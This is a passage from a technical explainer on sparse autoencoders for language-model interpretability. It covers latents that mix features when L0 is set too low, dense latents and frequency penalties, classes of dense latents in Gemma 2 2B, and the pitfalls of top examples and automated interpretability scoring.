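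In one case, adding a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents produced one that fired on references to CSS style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. The theory predicts this kind of overlap.

### When L0 is too low

A wider SAE can give more concepts their own latents, but it still has to leave some concepts out if the limit on how many latents can fire at once is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that setting that limit too low produces the same kind of mixing even when the SAE has enough latents for every feature.

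Their smaller test has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present on 40% of tokens, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature, but none of each other. When the correlations were −0.4, these latents mixed in a negative amount of the first feature, and when the correlations were zero, they did not mix in any of it. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

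The negative mixtures could be especially common in language, since most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of a "Harry Potter" feature merely because the two rarely occur together.

The larger test has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with randomly chosen correlations. The most common feature is present on about a third of tokens and the rarest on 5%, and the true L0 is 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned every feature. With an L0 of 18, some latents became mixtures but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most common features were affected most.

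### How the plot ranks the wrong SAE first

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE from the 50 true directions and also limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with its mixed latents. They tested other values of L0 and found that the trained SAE had the lower error whenever L0 was below 11. A researcher who judged training methods by plotting error against L0 would therefore reject one that recovered the true dictionary.

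Even if no SAE can be right with five latents when about 11 features are present, the two SAEs in the plot fail in different ways. The SAE with the true directions leaves features out, but each latent still stands for one feature, so a person could read its latents and get an incomplete but accurate description of the token. The trained SAE's latents would give a misleading description.

A smooth curve of error against sparsity is weak evidence that no L0 is correct. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports such a curve, with no bump or knee, and takes it as some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition. But training lowers the error at small values of L0 by mixing concepts, which could smooth out a knee that the true dictionary would show.

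### Why training moves away from the correct dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about this pressure. Both assume perpendicular features, an encoder that uses the same directions as the decoder, and no offsets. In the first, if two features sometimes occur together and only one latent may fire, the SAE with the lowest error has a latent that mixes the two features. The second covers any number of features and shows that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error.

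The proof of the second theorem starts from the correct dictionary and tilts the latent for one feature, i, by a small amount ε towards another feature, j. On some tokens, latent i fires and feature j is present, but the limit on L0 prevents latent j from firing. The tilted latent recovers part of feature j there, which reduces the squared error by about 2ε · mᵢ · mⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. On the other tokens where latent i fires, the tilt adds error, but only in proportion to ε².

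With strengths of 1 and a tilt of 0.1, the error falls by about 0.20 on a token where j is present but left out, and rises by about 0.01 on a token where j is absent. The gain on one token therefore offsets the loss on about 20. The ratio of gain to loss grows as the tilt shrinks, so some small tilt always lowers the mean error, provided that such omissions sometimes happen. They happen whenever a token has more active features than the SAE may use.

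The theorem doesn't quite match the experiments, however. It predicts a pull towards positive mixing between any two features that occur together, even independent ones, but the trained SAEs showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. This is probably because the theorem leaves out the decoder's offset. An offset can supply an omitted feature's average strength on every token, and a latent then improves the reconstruction only by tracking departures from that average. Hedging depends on correlation for the same reason. The difference probably matters little in a language model, where few concepts are likely to be exactly independent.

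Too low an L0 early in training also does lasting damage. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature data while moving L0 gradually to the correct value of 11, then held it there for the last 5,000 of 30,000 steps. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones. They suggest that the mixtures from the early steps are a local minimum that training can't easily leave, whereas too high an L0 creates no comparable pressure to mix features. If so, it is safer to start high and come down when the right value is unknown.

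### Estimating the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents have taken in part of the same common concept, their directions should resemble one another. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = 2 / (h(h − 1)) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

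Here h is the number of latents and dᵢ is the direction of latent i. If two latents represent perpendicular features but each has a similarity of 0.3 to the same third feature, their similarity to each other is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. c_dec is zero for a correct dictionary of perpendicular features, but it can't reach zero in a large real dictionary, where directions have to overlap. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would give a c_dec of about 0.017. Researchers therefore have to train SAEs at many values of L0 and find where c_dec is lowest.

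In the 50-feature test, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and the minimum stayed near there when the features had to overlap in 40 dimensions. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present on a token. So the right L0 depends on the SAE's width as well as the model, and a narrower SAE should have fewer latents firing on each token. This fits the SynthSAEBench results, where an L0 of about 25 suited most SAEs although the data had a true L0 of 34, since those SAEs had a quarter as many latents as there were features. Even at the right L0, the SAE with 25 latents mixed in features that had no latent of their own, so a correct L0 doesn't prevent the hedging caused by too little width.

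Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. They also tested the SAEs with sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a labelled concept from only a few latents. Performance across more than 100 probing tasks peaked near an L0 of 200.

This agreement is the best evidence that the toy results carry over, though neither metric directly measures whether a latent stands for one concept. A classifier that can combine 16 latents might cancel out some of the mixing between them, and c_dec would also rise if an SAE learned many related concepts whose true directions are similar.

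If the estimate is right, many published SAEs are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most open SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, had an L0 below 100. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that the right value is about 200 to 250. The range of 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparing SAEs is almost entirely below that. However, the figure of 200 comes from SAEs of one width on a few layers of two small models, so it is more a reason to test higher values elsewhere than a target.

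Some evidence also favours a low L0. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made it harder to use short patterns of tokens to explain when latents fire, even while it improved the prediction of labelled properties. That is a real drawback for anyone who wants to read the latents. But a short pattern describes only when a latent fires, and a latent that fires on a single concept can still have a decoder direction that adds parts of several others.

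Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that some c_dec curves have a broad, shallow minimum, including the one for layer 5 of Gemma, so the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best value. It also doesn't always agree with probing, particularly when L0 is high. They recommend using it with other tests where those exist, and think it is most useful for models that lack labelled data, such as those trained on biology or chemistry. Training many SAEs to find one value of L0 also takes a lot of compute. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well in toy models but needed extensive manual tuning on language models.

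### One average for different latents and tokens

A single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this by projecting activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B onto the decoder directions. A latent that mixes many concepts should have a small positive or negative overlap with almost every vector, which spreads its projections widely around zero. The spread was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and narrow at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a separate group of large projections appeared. They suspect that between 200 and 750 some latents became cleaner while others began to mix concepts.

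The choice of L0 seems to matter less when each latent has its own threshold. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, whereas a BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all latents after training. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at probing when L0 was high, and their c_dec rose much less. In the toy model, their L0 also stayed close to the true value across a wide range of sparsity weights.

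The right number of latents also varies by token. If one token contains a single concept and the next contains three, the true L0 averages 2, but a TopK SAE with k = 2 allows one latent too many on the first token and one too few on the second. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that forcing every token to use exactly k latents is probably not ideal. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs let the number vary between tokens.

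*AdaptiveK* (2025) sets k separately for each input. A simple linear model estimates the complexity of the text from its activation vector, and a formula assigns more latents to more complex text, within a fixed minimum and maximum. But complexity is only a stand-in for the number of concepts present, so this method still can't establish that each token has received the right number of latents.

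## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

An SAE with a reasonable L0 can still have some latents that fire almost all the time, because L0 doesn't show how firing is spread across latents. Researchers usually call a latent dense if it fires on more than about 10% of tokens. Dense latents are often hard to read, and they can account for much of the reconstruction. Researchers disagree about whether they are a fault of SAE training or reflect signals that language models really do hold on most tokens.

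### How a healthy L0 hides dense latents

Let aᵢₜ be 1 if latent i fires on token t and 0 if it doesn't. With N tokens and M latents,

L0 = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵢ aᵢₜ = Σᵢ (1/N) Σₜ aᵢₜ = Σᵢ pᵢ = M · p̄

Here pᵢ is the firing frequency of latent i and p̄ is the mean frequency. Swapping the two sums only changes whether we count firings token by token or latent by latent. A penalty proportional to L0 therefore depends only on the mean frequency, not on how the frequencies vary across latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made this point in a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They add that nearly the same argument applies to TopK SAEs, where k fixes L0.

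The penalty also does not keep a useful latent rare. Suppose a latent's direction is at right angles to the others. If it fires with its correct value v on some token, the squared error falls by v² and the penalty rises by λ. Firing therefore lowers the loss whenever v² > λ, no matter how often the latent fires on other tokens. If most activation vectors have a large component along some direction, a latent for that direction will fire on most tokens.

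Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, and 50 of its latents fire on half of all tokens. Those 50 are 0.3% of the dictionary, but they account for 25 of the 100 latents active on an average token. The other 16,334 account for the remaining 75, so they fire on 0.46% of tokens on average, compared with 0.61% if all latents fired equally often. Neither L0 nor the firing frequency of a typical latent would look unusual.

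The dense latents' share of the reconstruction can be even larger. A latent that fires on a share p of tokens, always with strength s, removes about p(1 − p)s² from the mean squared error if its direction is at right angles to the rest. The formula includes the factor 1 − p because the decoder's offset could supply the latent's average contribution without it. If the 50 dense latents have strength 3 and the others strength 1, the dense ones remove about 113 units of error and the others together remove about 75, so 0.3% of the dictionary accounts for 60% of the error reduction.

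Researchers usually look for dense latents in a histogram of firing frequencies, with frequency on a logarithmic axis because the values span several orders of magnitude. The mean firing frequency is L0 divided by the number of latents. Dense latents form a thin tail on the right, which is easy to overlook when it contains 50 of 16,384 latents. Multiplying each bar's height by its frequency gives the bar's contribution to L0, and the tail in this example contributes a quarter of the total.

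### Why an average interpretability score can miss them

Researchers often summarise an SAE by averaging an automated interpretability score over its latents. The score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's firing from a written description. Smith and colleagues described an extreme, hypothetical SAE for which this average is misleading. It has M latents and reconstructs vectors with N entries, where M is much larger than N. Of the latents, M − N each detect one pair of adjacent tokens, and the remaining N reconstruct everything else perfectly.

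The word-pair detectors are very easy to describe, while the other N latents may be no more readable than the model's own neurons. With 131,072 latents and vectors of 2,304 entries, N is 2,304, which is less than 2% of the latents. If the word-pair detectors score 0.9 for readability and the rest score 0.1, the unweighted average is still 0.89.

Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent's score by its firing frequency:

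weighted score = Σ pᵢ · scoreᵢ / Σ pᵢ

The weighted score is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all the firings in the text, which is closer to what a person sees when looking at the latents active on a sentence. If the 2,304 unreadable latents fire on every token and about one word-pair detector also fires on each, the weighted score is about 0.10.

An L0 above 2,300 would make the problem with this SAE obvious immediately, but milder cases are harder to spot. In the example with 50 dense latents, suppose the dense ones score 0.1 and the others 0.8. The plain average is still 0.80, but the average weighted by firings is 0.63, because a quarter of all firings come from dense latents that nobody can describe.

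Random samples of latents can also miss the dense ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored 1,000 latents from each of their SAEs automatically and had people judge 405 in total. Fewer than 0.06% of the latents in each SAE were dense, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one dense latent on average, and the human study probably contained none. Their finding that three types of SAE were about equally readable is therefore almost no evidence about dense latents. They found separately that the dense latents in JumpReLU SAEs tend to be less readable.

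The weighted score depends on the text used to measure the frequencies. A latent for polite requests would count for more in chat data than in a collection of scientific papers. The score can also depend mostly on a few latents, so it is best read alongside the plain average.

### Which SAEs have the most dense latents

Several methods that improved the trade-off between error and L0 also increased the number of dense latents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) described an attempt to avoid the way an L1 penalty shrinks latents' values, by replacing it with the penalty (A/B) · tanh(Bx), where x is a latent's value. Near zero, this penalty rises as steeply as an L1 penalty with weight A, but it levels off at A/B, so it does almost nothing to shrink large values.

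At every L0, SAEs trained with a tanh penalty preserved more of the model's performance than those trained with an L1 penalty, often much more. They were also much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to a large increase in high-frequency latents, the densest of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. The L1 penalty may have been useful because it also penalizes strong activations. If that were the whole explanation, though, a high enough tanh penalty should have removed the dense latents, and it didn't.

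Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared three newer types of SAE on Gemma 2 9B, measuring how often each latent fired over about 10 million tokens. Compared with Gated SAEs, which also use thresholds but are trained with an L1 penalty, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The difference nearly disappeared in the sparsest SAEs. Results were mixed for latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens, and Gated SAEs with a higher L0 had considerably more of these than JumpReLU SAEs.

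Even 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents is nearly 80 latents. If each fires on at least 10% of tokens, together they make up about 8 or more of the latents active on an average token. All of these SAEs had an L0 (the average number of active latents per token) below 100.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs may already be close to the best trade-off available without dense latents. If so, removing the dense latents from a JumpReLU SAE would also remove much of its advantage in reconstruction. A reply under *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a forum post about the same work, says, as a guess, that training with an L1 penalty would get rid of the dense latents, but that nobody had checked. The L1 penalty would also worsen the trade-off.

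In June 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gave counts for its own SAEs:

| SAE | L0 | Latents firing on over 1% of tokens | Latents firing on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard, with L1 penalty | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 had several times as many latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens as the Gated and standard SAEs, although its L0 was only about half theirs. At that threshold, only the TopK SAE was denser than the standard one, although the accompanying text describes both newer types as denser. The Gated SAE's extra latents fired on 0.1% to 1% of tokens.

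A TopK SAE with k = 100 had dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Results at lower values of k were much more encouraging, and Anthropic concluded that researchers should aim for sparser SAEs. But latents mix concepts when L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that one layer of Gemma 2 2B needs an L0 of 200 or more, which is in the range where dense latents should be most common. Lowering L0 may therefore remove a few conspicuous unreadable latents while causing many others to mix concepts slightly.

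The tanh penalty reappears in a later recipe for JumpReLU SAEs, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

### Penalising frequency directly

Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents without lowering L0. They added a term to the JumpReLU penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. Up to constant factors, the penalty is

λ · Σᵢ (pᵢ + pᵢ² / p₀)

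The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty. The squared term is larger than the first for latents that fire on more than a fraction p₀ of tokens. If p₀ is 10%, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens incurs 1.1 times the ordinary penalty, one that fires on 10% incurs twice the ordinary penalty, and one that fires on half incurs six times.

The squared term alone would discourage very rare latents as well as dense ones, though it would be simpler. For M latents, the sum of the squared frequencies equals M times the sum of the squared mean and the variance. If the mean is fixed, minimising this sum minimises the variance, which pulls rare latents up towards the mean and dense ones down. Keeping the L0 term leaves the lower part of the histogram roughly unchanged.

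The SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated the dense latents and left the rest of the frequency histogram almost unchanged. Reconstruction error at a given L0 was slightly higher than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. This counts against the idea that JumpReLU SAEs owe most of their advantage to dense latents.

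The effect on interpretability depended on how Smith and colleagues averaged the scores. Plain averages showed no clear pattern. By the frequency-weighted score, nearly every SAE became less readable as L0 rose, but those with the new penalty became more readable again at high L0. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this. The SAEs with the new penalty generally had better weighted scores than standard JumpReLU SAEs, though Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.

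Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty is an improvement, partly because it might only split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as unreadable. Such a split can lower the penalty. With p₀ at 10%, a latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 3.0 to the sum, while ten latents that divide its firings equally, at 5% each, add 0.75 altogether. The split doesn't change L0, and it doesn't change the reconstruction if all ten latents have the original latent's direction.

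The weighted scores are some evidence against this explanation. If ten pieces had the same low score as the original latent, the weighted score wouldn't change, because their frequencies add up to the original frequency. An increase suggests that whatever replaced the dense latents is easier to describe. But a piece may be easier for a language model to describe only because it is rarer. Smith and colleagues found that scores fell as frequency rose in SAEs at every level of sparsity, so a better score might not mean that the pieces correspond to anything in the model.

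A reader of the post objected that dense latents might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses on most tokens, in which case splitting them would take the SAE further from the model's features even if the scores improved. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter, given that the usual sparsity penalty relates to keeping the description of each activation vector short. Dense latents do well by that standard. Recording whether a latent fires takes 1 bit per token, or 2 bits per firing, if it fires on half of tokens, and about 9 bits per firing if it fires on 0.5% of them. Replacing one dense latent with many rare ones would therefore tend to lengthen the description.

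Google DeepMind nonetheless adopted a frequency penalty for its next public collection. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Their main sparsity penalty is the squared distance between L0 and a target, which does not depend on how firing is spread over latents, so they added a second penalty on latents that fire often. With a strong enough version of this second penalty, they eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, they used the frequency penalty for all the models in the collection.

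Among the remaining latents, those that fired more often were still slightly less interpretable. The histograms also can't show what happened to any signal the missing latents would have carried. If a signal is present on half of all tokens and no latent may fire on more than 10%, covering it takes at least five latents. Any part of the signal they don't cover has to go into the decoder's offset or the reconstruction error.

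### Evidence that dense latents come from the model

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) makes the best case for keeping dense latents. It mainly studies the original Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Its first experiment tests whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training procedure.

They took an SAE trained on layer 25, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and set the activation vectors' components in that subspace to zero. Then they trained a new SAE on the altered vectors. For comparison, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

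A new SAE trained on activations without the dense subspace learned virtually no dense latents. When the other subspace was removed instead, dense latents appeared as usual. Longer training didn't reduce their number. Dense latents evidently come from something in the activation vectors rather than from SAE training alone.

The experiment shows that the cause of the dense latents lies in the activations, but not whether the model uses the subspace, or for what. If the activations varied strongly in some directions that the model didn't use, squared error would still favour dense latents for them, and removing those directions would have the same effect.

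### Opposed pairs

Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. They gave each latent a score:

sᵢ = the largest value, over all other latents j, of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent i. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues checked for such pairs and found none. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern also held in TopK SAEs and on GPT-2.

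Each pair stores one number that can be positive or negative, as in the earlier construction with 2d latents. That construction uses a pair for every entry of the vector, but real SAEs seem to use pairs for only a small part of the space.

If the 50 latents that each fire on half of all tokens form 25 opposed pairs, then on every token one latent in each pair fires, and the SAE records 25 signed numbers. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*, proposes letting one latent take both signs. This would replace the 50 latents with 25, but each would fire on every token, so the signal would be no sparser.

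Dense signals also make it harder to find the right axes. L0, the number of latents active on a token, can favour one rotation of the axes over another only when many activation vectors lie along a single axis. If two signals span a plane and both are nonzero on almost every token, the plane can be represented by two pairs of latents, with each pair pointing in opposite directions along one of two perpendicular axes. L0 is then 2 on almost every token for nearly every choice of those axes.

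*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper from 2025, found that dense latents span much the same subspace when the random seed changes, but that the individual latents differ. This makes it risky to label an individual dense latent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may have found the right subspace but the wrong directions within it.

### Six kinds of dense latent

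Sun and colleagues then tried to work out what the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B do and sorted some of them into six classes.

| Class | What its latents follow | Evidence for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | The reading along the latent's direction has a rank correlation above 0.4, positive or negative, with that distance |
| Context-binding | A topic or idea that differs from text to text | Steering the model along the direction shifts its output towards that topic |
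| Nullspace | Parts of the activation vector with little direct effect on the next token | A sizeable part of the encoder direction lies in the 10 directions that affect the output least |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" and "in" | The part of speech predicts whether the latent fires |
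| PCA | The direction in which the activation vectors vary most | The latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

Dense firing is easiest to accept in the position latents. Predicting a full stop requires knowing roughly how far into the sentence a token is, so this information is relevant on every token and has no reason to be sparse. Sun and colleagues measured the correlations on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They also found that adding line breaks only as formatting did not affect the latents that track paragraphs, which suggests that the model follows the real paragraph structure.

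Alphabet latents directly affect the output. One in layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. Of the 114 alphabet latents in that layer, only 21 were dense, about a fifth of the layer's dense latents. Rarer latents cover longer beginnings such as "br" and fire on about 0.6% of tokens. A reader looking only at the text on which the R latent fires could easily miss the pattern, because it concerns the next token.

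The evidence for meaningful-word latents is weaker. Sun and colleagues used about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English text labelled by part of speech. No single part of speech predicted the firing well, so they combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one category. This category reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. Since the category and the firing are both yes-or-no, the AUC is the average of the share of firings that fall on meaningful words and the share of non-firings that fall on other words. The description is therefore wrong about a fifth of the time. It may also not be the category the model uses, because they built it after narrower ones had failed.

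The term "PCA latent" describes only geometry. These latents are generally not readable, and Sun and colleagues couldn't fit them into any other class. Changing L0 or dictionary size neither removed them nor added many more. But the class is small. If dense latents existed only because squared error rewards covering the directions of greatest variance, many of them should line up with the first few such directions. Apart from one opposed pair, they don't, even when the top five directions are taken together.

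The classes also appear at different depths. Sentence and paragraph trackers are common before layer 10, context-binding latents are common in the middle layers, and alphabet latents are dense only at the very end. The dense subspace changes along with them. Layers 0 to 4 share one version, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers have a third. Training noise would be unlikely to follow the order in which a language model processes text, which is a good reason to think that many dense latents have some function.

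### Latents whose topic depends on the text

The context-binding latents are the most relevant to the idea that every latent should stand for one concept. They fire over long stretches of text and seem to track a specific idea within each text, but that idea can differ between texts. In one text, a latent in layer 12 appeared to track facts about a casino, while its opposite tracked the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents appeared to track healthcare and a press conference.

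Sun and colleagues tested this by steering, which means pushing the activation vectors along a latent's direction while the model writes. For each opposed pair, they had Gemma 2 2B continue a text without steering, then steered towards one latent, and then steered towards its opposite. A language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages where one latent had fired or to those where the other had. Because a continuation might have been closer to one topic even without steering, they took only the cases where steering changed the judgement and counted how often it changed in the intended direction.

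For several pairs in the middle layers, steering reliably moved the text towards the intended topic. For the 11 pairs that did best, they then compared how often the judge could not decide:

| Examples shown to the judge | Share of judgements that were unclear |
|---|---|
| Passages from the same text | 2–5% |
| Passages from other texts | 53–80% |

They read this as a sign that the latents track whichever idea is active, somewhat like a label that the model can attach to different things. The contrast in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because a continuation of a text about a casino will usually resemble some passage from that text more than passages about unrelated subjects, regardless of the steering. The intended changes of topic are better evidence because they depend on the direction of steering. Even so, the latents might stand for some general property that nobody has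 put into words, and Sun and colleagues don't rule this out.

If their reading is right, no fixed description will ever be satisfactory for some latents. The passages that activate such a latent would look unrelated across texts, and its automated score would probably be low, even though the latent has a consistent role in the model. The low score would then be due as much to looking for a fixed description as to the quality of the SAE.

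### Latents that control the model's confidence

The nullspace latents are even harder to interpret from the text they fire on, and the tokens they promote are mostly uninterpretable too. But they are the clearest example of a dense latent with a known mechanism.

A language model's final matrix turns the activation vector into a score for every possible next token. Activation vectors can have large components along directions that have almost no direct effect on these scores. But the model rescales the vector to a standard size just before applying the matrix. A large component along one of these directions makes the vector longer, so the rescaling shrinks the other components.

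Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3 and the quiet part has length 4. The whole vector then has length 5, and dividing by that length shrinks the part that affects the scores to 0.6. Without the quiet part, its length would be 1. If the gap between two tokens' scores would have been 2 without the quiet part, the likelier token would have had a probability of 88%. With the quiet part, the gap is 1.2 and the probability is 77%, so the model is less confident even though the quiet part doesn't favour any token.

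Sun and colleagues tested for this effect by holding the activation vector's component along a latent's direction constant and measuring the change in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did, and one opposed pair stood out. Removing this pair's signal lowered the entropy, and the effect mostly disappeared when they held the rescaling factor fixed. The pair's activity also correlated strongly with the model's entropy on ordinary text. These results fit the mechanism well.

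Effects on entropy don't explain all the nullspace latents. In layer 25, these made up about 40% of the dense latents, but some had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that those carry other internal signals. Knowing that a latent points into the nullspace narrows down what it could be doing, but a person still can't say what it represents.

### The dense latents that remain unread

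Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they studied. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of several sparse features, as critics of dense latents had feared. Nobody has a reliable way to tell such a mixture from a real dense signal. The team's interpretations also come mainly from one model, with a single dictionary size and sparsity level per layer.

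Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025) reported a similar proportion for a cross-layer transcoder, a related kind of dictionary that predicts the outputs of certain layers from their inputs instead of reconstructing one set of activation vectors. The researchers found plausible interpretations for 6 of the 10 densest of its 30 million features. Many of these interpretations involved simple grammar or tokenisation, such as commas, newlines and likely ends of sentences.

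The researchers had expected training with 30 million features to split dense features into rarer ones. Because 10 dense features survived, they suspect that all 10 have an interpretable role. Survival doesn't show this, because a feature that lowers the error can survive even if no one can interpret it. The dense features in the transcoder also did not form opposed pairs. Even the two most nearly opposite in meaning, for places where a sentence is likely or unlikely to end, had a similarity of only −0.14. The pairs in SAEs may therefore reflect how an SAE stores a signed number more than how the model uses it.

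Researchers know roughly what the position and entropy signals do, so these signals could help settle whether penalties on frequency do any harm. One could train two SAEs on the same activations, one with the penalty and one without, and look for each signal in both. If the penalty replaced a sentence-position latent with separate latents for the beginning, middle and end of a sentence, little would be lost. If it left fragments with no distinct meaning, the SAE would describe the model less well despite its better frequency histogram. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that an SAE set aside part of its capacity for dense subspaces and not require everything in the model to be sparse.

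## Top examples and written explanations

Most descriptions of latents begin with top examples, the stretches of text on which a latent fires most strongly. A person or a language model looks for what the examples have in common and writes a short description. But the strongest firings are a tiny, unrepresentative fraction of a latent's activity, so they can make the latent look more readable than it is.

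### Why top examples flatter a latent

Suppose a latent fires on 1% of 100 million tokens, or a million times. Its 20 top examples cover 0.002% of those firings. If a second concept caused 10% of the firings, 20 random examples would miss it only about 12% of the time. But top examples are the strongest firings, so a concept that activates the latent slightly less strongly can be missing from the list entirely.

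Suppose concept A causes half of the feature's million firings and an unrelated concept B causes the other half. The strengths follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 5 for A and 4 for B. The curves overlap, and a random B firing is stronger than a random A firing about a quarter of the time. But a firing needs a strength of about 8.9 to reach the top 20, which is 3.9 standard deviations above A's mean and 4.9 above B's. On average, about 20 A firings and 0.2 B firings are that strong, so a reader would usually see 20 examples of A and none of B.

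Relying on top examples is often reasonable, because strong firings matter more to the reconstruction and weak ones may be noise. In this example, however, B still accounts for about 40% of the latent's total squared activation.

Gao and colleagues report that most latents in their GPT-2 small SAEs seemed interpretable even on randomly chosen firings, which are a fairer test than top examples, though this was a subjective impression.

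Researchers knew about the problem before they applied SAEs to language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an early language model. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most in each of several collections of text. In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to dated historical events, and in novels, to people taking things out of bags and pockets.

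Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Sets for random directions in activation space had a pattern about as often as those for neurons, at 82%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be near one another and to have something in common. These percentages don't apply to SAEs, because an SAE latent is not a random direction and is inactive on most tokens, but the advice to check an interpretation on several datasets still applies.

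### How automated scoring works

An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers use language models to describe them and to score the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out a pipeline with four steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires.
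2. Show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the latent fires, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a description.
3. Give a language model only the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict where the latent fires.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded firings to get a score.

Collecting examples leaves out some latents because they fire too rarely. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the latents in a layer fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. The share that never fired fell to 5% when the text came in passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, so some latents needed longer passages to fire.

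The choice of examples in the second step affects the description. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions of more than 500 latents, written either from top examples or from examples across the whole range of firing strengths. They tested each description on 100 passages where the latent didn't fire and 100 where it did. The passages where it fired included ten from each decile of firing strength.

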